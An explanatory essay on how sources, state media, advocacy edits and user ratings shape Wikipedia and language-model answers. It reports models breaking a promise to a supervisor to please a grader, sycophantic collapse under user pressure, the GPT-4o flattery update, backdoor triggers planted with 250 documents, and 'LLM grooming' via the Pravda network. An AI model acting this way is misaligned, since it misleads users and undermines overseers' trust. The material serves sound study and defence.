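English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators in April 2026. This was a record low but still far too many for one clique to appoint, so studies of the site's political slant look for subtler problems than a takeover.

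The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured the slant of Wikipedia articles with a program that searched for phrases used more by one party in the US Congress than the other. Republicans, for example, tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". In their first study, from 2012, older articles leaned Democratic and newer ones were more balanced. According to Wikipedia's summary of the result, individual articles changed little through revision, and the average moved towards the centre because people added articles with the opposite slant.

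In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) matched Wikipedia articles on US politics with articles on the same topics in Encyclopaedia Britannica, which is written by experts and paid editors. An earlier version of the study, described in beSpacific's *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?*, used 3,918 pairs. Greenstein and Zhu distinguished slant, which is negative for Democratic wording and positive for Republican wording, from bias, which is the size of the slant in either direction. If one article scores −0.4 and another +0.4, their average slant is zero but their average bias is 0.4.

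Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were also more biased, though the gap in bias narrowed as a Wikipedia article was revised more. Wikipedia's articles contained more partisan phrases in total because they are longer, but per word the two encyclopedias hardly differed. Someone who reads only the first few paragraphs of an article may therefore notice no difference.

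They and Grace Gu then followed individual contributors in *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* (2021). People tended to edit articles that slanted against their own views, and content became more moderate over time. Between 80 and 90 percent of that moderation came from strongly partisan contributors editing less, and the rest came from contributors moderating their own wording.

David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, measured sentiment instead of partisan phrases. Rozado had a language model judge whether passages naming public figures were positive or negative. Passages naming right-leaning American politicians, judges and journalists tended to be mildly to moderately more negative than those naming left-leaning ones. He found no such pattern for British members of parliament or American think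 tanks.

### Why the baseline decides so much

Suppose 40 percent of Wikipedia's sentences about the copper mine's safety record are critical. The figure is also 40 percent in the twelve reliable sources, but it is 10 percent in an industry handbook and 80 percent on the residents' website. The article is then neutral compared with the sources, 30 points too harsh compared with the handbook, and 40 points too favorable compared with the website. All three comparisons are correct, but none of them measures how safe the mine was.

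Congress is a baseline of this kind. Its midpoint lies between the two American parties of a particular period and moves when they do. If one party uses the same term for something as most scientists, an article that copies the scientists will score as partisan. Britannica is a better check on editing because it covers the same topics, but the comparison would miss any slant its editors share with Wikipedia's.

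Rozado implicitly assumes that left-leaning and right-leaning figures should, on average, appear in equally warm passages. That would be fair if the two groups had behaved equally well and the press had covered them equally. If more politicians on one side had criminal convictions, accurate articles about them would be more negative. His result still needs an explanation, especially since it appears in several groups of Americans. To tell whether editors or their sources are responsible, someone would have to use his method to score both the sources that editors cited and those they rejected.

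A study that relies on averages can miss capture even if it has a good baseline. In 2011, when the group was already in control, Kubelka and Šoštarić had experts compare 250 Croatian Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. The experts judged 91 percent of the Wikipedia articles neutral, against 98 percent of the encyclopedia's. A captured edition can still be sound on uncontroversial subjects. If a group distorts 500 articles out of 200,000, a random sample of 250 will on average include fewer than one of them.

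The studies can therefore show that Wikipedia differs from a specific alternative, in which direction, and whether the gap is growing, but not that the articles are wrong or that anyone excluded the other side. For American politics, they fairly consistently find a modest lean towards the Democrats.

### Two readings of the same slant

Critics and defenders explain that lean differently. Critics such as Sanger, whom editors banned in June 2026, think that insiders use procedure to exclude dissent. In their account, when an editor adds a conservative source, others point to a list that rates it unreliable, revert the edit, and accuse the editor of disruption, until the editor gives up. The complaint is hard to raise on Wikipedia because much of the criticism appears in places that editors aren't allowed to cite. The Signpost (2026) notes that Sanger campaigned on Fox News and other right-wing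 outlets, some of which Wikipedia has deprecated.

Defenders answer that slant is mostly a sign of unfinished work and falls as more people with different views edit a page. According to Wikipedia's own article on the subject, pages with many politically opposed editors are at least as neutral as comparable sources. Wikipedia is an interested party here, but Shi and colleagues' finding that mixed teams write better articles supports the claim.

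The gap with Britannica narrows as the same article is revised, which also fits the defenders' account. But heavily revised articles are usually about famous subjects with plentiful sources, and might have been more balanced anyway. The 2012 result fits less well, because most of the balancing in that study came from new articles. A reader of an older article gets little benefit from a newer one that leans the other way.

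When partisan contributors leave, it could mean that Wikipedia's safeguards are working or that they are biased. If zealots of both parties lose interest after meeting opposition, the page improves. If conservatives leave because administrators block them for things that liberals get away with, the remaining editors will look moderate because the people who disagreed with them are gone. Croatian Wikipedia also became more harmonious as its critics left.

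Researchers could test for bias directly by comparing additions of similar length and sourcing quality, some favourable to Republicans and some to Democrats. They would count how often editors revert the additions and how often the contributors end up blocked. A large, consistent gap would support the critics, while equal treatment would support the defenders, at least on procedure. The researchers would need to judge source quality independently, because the critics also dispute the fairness of Wikipedia's own source ratings.

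On present evidence, the defenders have the better case for busy pages on American politics, where editors with opposing views turn up and the measured gap narrows. The critics have the better case for subjects that few people edit, where one determined group can dominate even in a large language edition, as Grabowski and Klein argued about wartime Poland. The critics also have a stronger argument about sources, because more editors can make an article a fairer summary of the accepted sources, but if those sources share a blind spot, the article will reproduce it more faithfully.

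### The congressional inquiry

In August 2025 two Republicans on the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organised manipulation of Wikipedia. The committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025) cites one report of possibly systematic efforts to add antisemitic and anti-Israel material, and another of pro-Kremlin messages in Wikipedia articles and in news outlets used to train chatbots. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation for documents about editors who had broken its rules, about its tools for detecting manipulation, and about its response. They were particularly interested in foreign individuals and people at universities with federal funding.

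Part of the allegation is well founded. The Arbitration Committee had banned people for secretly coordinating edits about Israel and Palestine. But it had acted against canvassers on both sides, while the lawmakers mentioned only the anti-Israel ones in their announcement. The lawmakers also treated the manipulation as a failure of enforcement, although many of the cases are known because Wikipedia's volunteers investigated them.

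The inquiry is a form of outside pressure too. Politicians are interested parties, because many Wikipedia articles are about them or about conflicts on which they have positions. They also have unusual powers. The committee running the inquiry can issue subpoenas, and its letter asked for the names, network addresses and activity logs of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. Honest volunteers may reasonably decide to edit articles on beetles instead of Gaza. If enough of them do, the articles on Gaza will be left to people who are paid to edit them or feel very strongly about the subject, and the inquiry will have made capture easier.

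Governments can criticise Wikipedia without this effect. Croatia's education minister was right in 2013, and he only told pupils publicly what was wrong and where to read instead. People could check whether Jasenovac was an extermination camp without identifying any editor.

### When each failure appears

To capture a Wikipedia edition, a group must be large enough to win votes, which takes few people in a small edition. Suppose that 20 people vote regularly and eight of them belong to a clique, which loses every contested vote 12 to 8. With ten sockpuppets the clique wins 18 to 12, and if it then appoints a friendly checkuser, nobody will find the sockpuppets. Once the group controls appointments, it can choose its own supervisors and make a temporary majority last.

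How long the capture lasts depends on whether anyone outside can overrule the group. Croatian editors had no outsider both able and willing to do so because, as Johnson and colleagues explain, the Foundation takes direct action only in rare legal or safety cases. It has since intervened elsewhere, banning 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa in December 2022, including seven administrators of Arabic Wikipedia, for what it described as propaganda with a conflict of interest. A human rights group accused the Saudi government of controlling them.

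An outside authority such as the Wikimedia Foundation has its own risks. When it bans editors without giving reasons, as with the Serbian bans, honest editors can't tell which behaviour to avoid, and partisans can describe the banned editors as martyrs. Anyone who gained influence over the Foundation would also gain influence over more than 300 language editions. Publishing the evidence behind its decisions reduces both risks, but sometimes exposes witnesses to retaliation.

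A bias can become entrenched simply because editors accept one pool of sources and nobody has the time or standing to challenge it, even without a clique, a rigged vote or a broken rule. An appeal would not help much, because an outside panel applying the same sourcing rules would confirm the article. Having few active editors worsens the problem by making a challenge even less likely.

Comparison with something outside the pool is more useful. Croatian readers could learn the truth about Jasenovac by opening the German article, whose editors had chosen their sources independently. For the copper mine, a hydrologist from another country might read the well tests. Her answer might still favour the firm, but it would not depend on which newspapers Wikipedia's editors trust.

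## Can interested parties change a model's answers by changing what it reads?

They can, but how easily depends on how much other people have written about the subject and whether the model reads the text in training or in retrieval. In training, text written by the mining firm competes with everything else written about the spill, and it can't affect answers until a new model is trained on it. In retrieval, the text only has to appear in current search results, but it stops affecting answers once it drops out of them.

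### 125 edits about animals

Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, adds accurate facts about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles. It had made 125 such edits on 115 pages, including those on McDonald's, the American senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck used the edits as training documents to see how they affect a language model.

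The researchers used 170 questions about the companies and people in those articles. Eighty were about animal welfare, such as Aldi's policy on it, and 90 were about other topics, such as how many stores Aldi has. If the edits affected only the answers about animal welfare, the cause was the content of the edits rather than something like the companies' fame.

The first experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. For each document and each question, the researchers calculated the direction in which training on it would push the weights. If the two directions are close, the document probably helps the model with that question. The researchers paired 36 of the edits with another section of the same article, so by chance half of the closest documents would be about animals. For the animal-welfare questions, 68 percent of the five closest documents were about animals,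 compared with about half for the other questions.

The second experiment trained a smaller model on 236 documents, half from the edited articles and half from ordinary Wikipedia articles, then estimated how the model's predictions would have changed if any one document had been missing. In each of five runs, with the documents in different orders, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions all came from the group, compared with about five of the ten for the other questions. The edits that repeatedly ranked among the most influential gave concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027. Scorecard ratings and brief political statements had less influence.

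Finally, they trained one copy of the small model on 118 animal-welfare sections and another on 118 ordinary ones. They measured each copy's perplexity, which is roughly how many words it is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| | Animal-welfare text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on ordinary articles | 12.4 | 11.4 |

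The three results agree, but they support a weaker conclusion than the study's. A model that has just read a text will predict it better, whatever the subject. In the second experiment, the ordinary articles had nothing to do with animal welfare, so they were a weak comparison for questions about hens. The first experiment has the fairest comparison and the smallest effect, about three and a half of the top five documents instead of two and a half. The researchers acknowledge that none of the experiments looked at what a chatbot tells a user. The study's subtitle refers to the "values" of language models, but a model can learn to predict sentences about cages without giving more weight to hens' welfare.

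The setup also differs greatly from real pretraining. In the second experiment, the group's text made up half of the documents. If each edit is 200 words long and a developer trains on 2 trillion words, the 125 edits make up one word in 80 million, or one in 16 million if the developer gives Wikipedia five times its normal weight. The researchers still expect the effect to be only two to five times weaker in a large commercial model, partly because news stories and press releases repeat the same facts.

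That estimate looks much too optimistic. They are right that the share of all text is a poor guide, because the amount of other text the model reads about one restaurant chain's eggs matters more, and there may be very little of it. But if other pages carry the same facts, the model might have learned them without Wikipedia. Someone could test this by asking commercial models from before and after the edits about the 115 subjects, and about similar companies whose articles the group did not edit. Without such a test, the study's claim that the edits have already shaped the leading models is a plausible guess.

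### Is it a fault if the edits are true?

If the edits do reach chatbots, someone who asks about the restaurant chain Olive Garden will learn that its owner promised to stop using eggs from caged hens and that campaigners have criticised its slow progress. Both claims are true, and the group followed Wikipedia's rules, so it is hard to say what a developer should correct. The resident who adds the newspaper's report on the wells to the article about the mine would be doing the same thing, and a model that learned from that edit would be more accurate.

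The best argument against the edits is that together they can violate due weight, making animal welfare more prominent than it is in reliable sources, even if every addition is accurate. The group looked for one kind of fact on 115 pages, and nobody checked the same pages for missing facts about wages or food prices. Another Wikipedia editor can shorten a paragraph that takes up too much of an article, but a developer training on millions of articles won't notice it.

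The study also recommends this kind of editing to advocacy organisations as cheap and practical. Poultry producers could follow the same advice by adding 125 accurate facts about the price of eggs. If both sides do it, the articles may improve. But many subjects have only one organised side, and on those subjects what the model reads will favour whoever made the edits.

Still, as far as the experiments can show, the edits mattered only for questions about animals, and people who ask about animal welfare presumably want facts about it. It would be a fault if a model brought up cages when asked about Aldi's stores, or if its answer about eggs mentioned the criticism but left out the promise. Developers can check for both faults, and neither would justify removing accurate text because campaigners wrote it. Secret paid editing is worse, though, because other editors don't know what to check.

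### Governments as authors

Governments can publish much more than a group of volunteers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports six studies of how government-controlled media affects language models. The researchers started with Chinese media because much of it can be traced to the state. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from a study app linked to the Communist Party.

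About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, contained the same runs of words. That is 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese documents, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. A government can therefore write a large part of what the web contains about it, even if it writes only a small part of the web overall.

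Developers of commercial models don't disclose their training data, so the researchers gave these models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general Chinese web. Their training data probably included the articles or copies of them.

The researchers gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, additional training on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80 percent of comparisons when asked in Chinese about Chinese politics, where no effect would have meant 50 percent. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary from one co-author's university, reports that other Chinese text had a smaller effect, so the language alone does not explain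 the change. But the model read these articles all together after its ordinary training, and the same number scattered through pretraining would probably have less effect.

The commercial models behaved as one would expect from this experiment. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 percent of cases. Across 37 countries that each have a dominant language of their own, answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. When the team repeated the work with newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, and every model still described China's institutions more favourably in Chinese.

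These comparisons cannot separate the effect of state media from the effect of censorship on everything else people write. In a country where criticising the president is dangerous, private bloggers will also write about him carefully. The government would still be responsible for the resulting slant, but a developer could not get rid of it by removing every state outlet from the training text.

*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect the effect is a by-product of how developers train models and that no government planned it. They worry that governments will now try to produce it on purpose. Readers of a party newspaper know who publishes it, but a chatbot can repeat the newspaper's account without naming any source.

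State media's share of training text varies widely between languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another open collection of training text. State media supplied 17.8 percent of the web pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, but only 0.2 to 0.6 percent in English.

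"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets published 58.5 percent of the state-media pages in Uyghur. In Norwegian Nynorsk, state media made up 7.7 percent of the web, but none of those pages came from government-controlled outlets. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Voice of America and its sister stations count as government-controlled in every year because the database behind the labels reclassified them in 2025.

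In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last part of this rise came mainly from publishers blocking the programs that collect web text. The number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The broadcasters may have had good reasons to protect their work, but blocking left a larger share of the collected pages to outlets that are happy for anyone to copy theirs.

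### How few documents are enough?

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, a phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears, for instance by producing nonsense. They found that a model more than twenty times larger did not require more documents.

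That result doesn't show that 250 documents could convince a model that the leak never reached the wells. A trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts what the planted documents teach about it, whereas the regional newspaper and the laboratory's results would contradict a false claim about the wells. A trigger also has no effect until somebody types it, while a changed belief would have to show up in answers to many ordinary questions, phrased in many ways.

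Medical research has come closer to changing what a model treats as true. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that replacing as little as 0.001 percent of medical training text with misinformation made a model's output measurably more harmful, and that standard tests missed the harm. The total amount of training text therefore offers little protection for contested facts. Only three of the twelve reliable sources on the spill discuss the wells, and a press office could publish more than three pages about the wells in an afternoon.

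### Leaving propaganda out of the training text

Tilde, a Latvian company, filtered its training data for state propaganda when it built TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. The developers first dropped websites on blacklists of domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of them banned in the EU through the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used a program to sort that text into 200 clusters according to which words tend to occur together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This second step removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

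Filtering by topic was a practical choice, since no company can read that many documents one by one. It also catches articles reposted on unlisted sites, which a blacklist misses.

But opponents of the Russian government write about the same subjects as its supporters, often in the same words, so a filter based on topics can delete an exile's essay against the war, a historian's work on Stalin's camps or a gay Russian's memoir along with the propaganda. The model then learns about the war mostly from text in other languages. This may well make its answers more accurate, but it will have less to draw on when a user asks what Russians are hearing or how Russian critics argue against the war. It may also be worse at recognising propaganda it later finds in a search.

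Wikipedia, by comparison, deprecates named outlets after a public discussion and leaves narrow exceptions. Tilde did at least publish the topics it removed, so outsiders can object to the removals.

Excluding text from controlled outlets does more harm in a small language. These outlets supply about a tenth of all the Uyghur text in the web data (58.5 percent of 17.8 percent). Deleting it would make a model worse at Uyghur without adding any independent Uyghur accounts. It might be better to keep the text but reduce its weight, or to label each document with its publisher so that the model can learn which publishers tend to make which claims. Adding missing text, such as books and archives from exiles, would help more, but it is slower and needs funding.

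### What a chatbot finds when it searches

The proportions are very different in retrieval. If a search returns four pages about the wells and the firm wrote three of them, the firm has supplied most of what the model reads before answering.

Li and colleagues tested whether state-media articles change models' answers to 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories. They gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, the articles to read, then asked the questions in the languages of the countries concerned. Articles about Crimea, for example, might state that the peninsula "rejoined Russia" or that Russia annexed it. When the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, the answers moved towards that country's claim. English-language articles for foreign readers had the strongest effect. When the researchers pooled articles from all the claimants, every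 model answered more consistently across languages.

A developer could copy this by making sure that a search on a dispute returns pages from more than one party, though that would not guarantee a correct answer. In the experiment, pooling also produced the lowest scores for "factuality", but the researchers defined that as agreement with Wikipedia. As one would expect, letting the models read Wikipedia raised that score in seven of eight comparisons. The experiment shows that the choice of sources changes the models' answers, but it can't show which sources make them more accurate.

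### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. One outside estimate puts its output at 3.6 million articles a year. Almost nobody reads these articles. One of the network's main English sites had an average of 955 visitors a month. Several researchers concluded that the articles are meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

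The evidence on whether this works seems contradictory. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that chatbots did so 5 percent of the time.

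| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways | 13 questions, each put in 1 way |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

Most of the difference comes from the prompts. Suppose somebody invents a story that the mining firm hid a second leak. In NewsGuard's "innocent" style, a user asks whether the firm did so. In the "leading" style, the user assumes the story is true and asks for details. In the "malign" style, the user is trying to produce misinformation and might ask for a news report on the hidden leak. A chatbot that writes the report has followed a bad instruction, whether or not it has read a page about a second leak. If it answered the other two prompts correctly, its failure rate would still be 33 percent, almost exactly the headline figure.

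NewsGuard later gave unpublished figures to the German broadcaster DW, whose *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025) reports that innocent and leading prompts produced wrong answers in about 16 percent of cases. If this means 16 percent of the 300 answers to those prompts, about 48 were wrong. NewsGuard counted 151 wrong answers in all, so about 103 came from the 150 malign prompts, a failure rate of about 69 percent. If DW instead meant 16 percent of all 450 answers, the failure rate for malign prompts would be about 53 percent. Either way, malign prompts produced more than half of the wrong answers.

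Several smaller differences help explain the rest of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral yes-or-no questions, while a leading question can prompt a sycophantic model to agree. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful, but Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They also ran their test in late April 2025, after fact-checkers had dealt with some of the stories. Results varied by chatbot, with Gemini supporting false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers and Copilot supplying most of the links to the network.

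The academics' most useful result is that answers linked to Pravda sites only when the questions concerned obscure claims. Three questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers linked to one. The other ten concerned obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and 34 of the 320 answers linked to one. The academics blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds little except unreliable pages. They argue that if grooming had worked, links to the network would have appeared for all kinds of questions.

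The researchers have good evidence that flooding the web does not overcome solid reporting. Their contrast between data voids and manipulation is less convincing. Every fabricated story starts out in a data void, because the only account of an invented event is the inventor's until a fact-checker notices it. The researchers concede that people can create voids deliberately, but doubt that this network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. Even if they are right, a user who gets the false answer is still misled. The audit also provides little evidence about training, since the chatbots could search the web.

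Rates have also varied in later tests. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects without mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their answers. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 percent refuted them.

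A chatbot's failure rate can thus be 5 percent or 70 percent depending on what people ask it. None of these studies shows how often ordinary users get such answers, because none sampled ordinary users' questions. The AI companies have that information, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish it in aggregate.

### Blocking and labelling sources in retrieval

GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites that chatbots should not use because investigators have traced them to malicious state actors. Developers do not seem to apply even existing sanctions lists consistently. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

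Blocking a site from retrieval is easier to undo than deleting it from the training text, because a developer who blocks a site by mistake can restore it the same day. But a chatbot can still find the blocked site's claims elsewhere. NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains, and that its articles are copies, so a chatbot can find the same claim at the original source. Sometimes the claim arrives through a page that no one would block, such as a Wikipedia article. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia editors steadily citing Pravda sites as sources.

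Chatbots could also do much better at telling users who runs the sites they cite. In the academic audit, 30 answers linked to a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, and only one of them identified the site as a source of disinformation. A third of the 30 treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which is false balance. GDI accepts that a chatbot may cite a hostile site if it makes the source clear and puts the claim in context.

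The same approach would work for parties that are not hostile. If the firm's website is the only one that describes how engineers repaired the waste pond, blocking it would leave the chatbot with no account of the repair. The chatbot could instead give the firm's account, name the firm as the source, and say that it found no other.

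## What happens when models learn from the ratings and objections of users?

Users can change a model's answers without publishing anything. If the developer trains the model on their ratings, everyone may later get different answers. Objecting during a conversation usually affects only that conversation. Both are useful ways to report an error such as the extra zero in the mining spill. But users can rate a wrong answer highly because they like it, or object to a correct one because they believe something else.

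### How ratings become a training signal

Developers collect ratings in two main forms. In a comparison, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the person judges a single answer. The second model, which developers train to predict people's choices, is called a reward model. It gives every answer a score, and a common formula, used for instance in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), turns two scores into a probability:

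P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer an answer that mentions the wells to one that leaves them out. The reward model will score the first answer about one point higher, because e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) is 0.73. The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, a step called reinforcement learning.

Now the firm asks 50 employees to rate the same pair of answers, and they all choose the one without the wells. That answer now leads by 77 votes to 73, so training pushes the chatbot towards leaving the wells out. Wikipedia's editors would call this canvassing and could look up the 50 accounts. An outsider can't inspect a developer's ratings, and the developer may see the 150 clicks but not who made them.

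A majority can have the same effect without organising. If most people who ask about the spill live in a town that depends on the mine for wages, they may sincerely prefer the reassuring answer.

A model trained on ratings from opposing camps may learn to agree with whoever is asking, because the ratings don't simply cancel out. A resident who asks whether the leak poisoned her well will probably rate a yes highly, and so will a manager who asks whether the arsenic is natural.

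### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This happened to OpenAI on a large scale when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

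The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured success partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model on. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the test.

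On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle changes publicly.

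A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback is especially weak on contested facts, because someone who reads that the wells are safe can rate the answer at once but may not learn for years whether it was true. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

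### Learning what the grader rewards

Dropping the thumbs ratings would not solve the whole problem, because reinforcement learning always needs a grader, a process that scores the model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns to follow its grader even when its developer wants something else. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training.

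The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that was hard to complete without a certain tool, and required them to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
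|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78. When the researchers tested harmless choices of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, although the rise was small or uncertain in some tests.

This grader scored computer code, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about chatbots trained on users' ratings. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a developer who writes an excellent rule about due weight but rewards whatever users like could get a model that can recite the rule but still gives the answers users rate highly. The model might also give a corrected answer only when it predicts that a grader will check it.

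### When a user objects

A sycophantic model can drop a correct answer because the user insists otherwise. A model can also keep its answer despite good evidence against it, which *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls stubbornness. A test that measures only sycophancy would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer.

Current models give way to persistent users. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a second model play a confidently wrong user who makes a new argument in every message. Each of the 100 opening questions contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The researchers counted a collapse only when the tested model stated the falsehood as a general truth in its own voice.

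| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include between two and eight questions per model that the model got wrong from the start. For models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed, which suggests that the arguments had not changed the model's assessment. Few people will argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, but a press officer might, and could then publish the last reply as the chatbot's view.

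A single message can be enough to make a model reject correct work. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models correct student solutions to engineering problems, along with a message from the student insisting that the work was wrong. Depending on the model, the models rejected between 1.6 and 50 percent of correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. The range suggests that sycophancy is avoidable in chatbots. However, the study did not test the same solutions with a neutral message, so some of the rejections may have been ordinary mistakes. The student also said that the professor and the answer key disagreed with the solution, which a careful tutor would take seriously before checking the calculations.

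Objections can also lead models to correct wrong answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66 percent of the questions correctly. When allowed a long reply to the challenge, it abandoned 13.6 percent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

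Lee derives a simple rule from this. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers abandoned, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

An empty objection therefore helps when *a* is below c / (c + k), which is 76 percent in this case. If the same model had started at 95 percent and kept the same rates, the objections would have lowered its accuracy by almost 11 points. Asking a model to reconsider is thus most useful on subjects where it is often wrong. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made correct answers wrong but did not fix wrong ones. Reply length may explain part of the disagreement, since Lee's model corrected only 12.3 percent of its wrong answers when it had to be brief.

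Ideally, a model would change its answer in response to evidence but not to insistence alone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared suggestions from a user with the same suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In the half of the questions where the model was wrong at first and the suggestion was right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21 percent of the time when it came from the user and 27 percent when it came from the source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. The model that best resisted a mistaken user was also the hardest to correct with a good source, and instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. A developer faces the same choice here between capture and entrenchment as when it reads the firm's letter.

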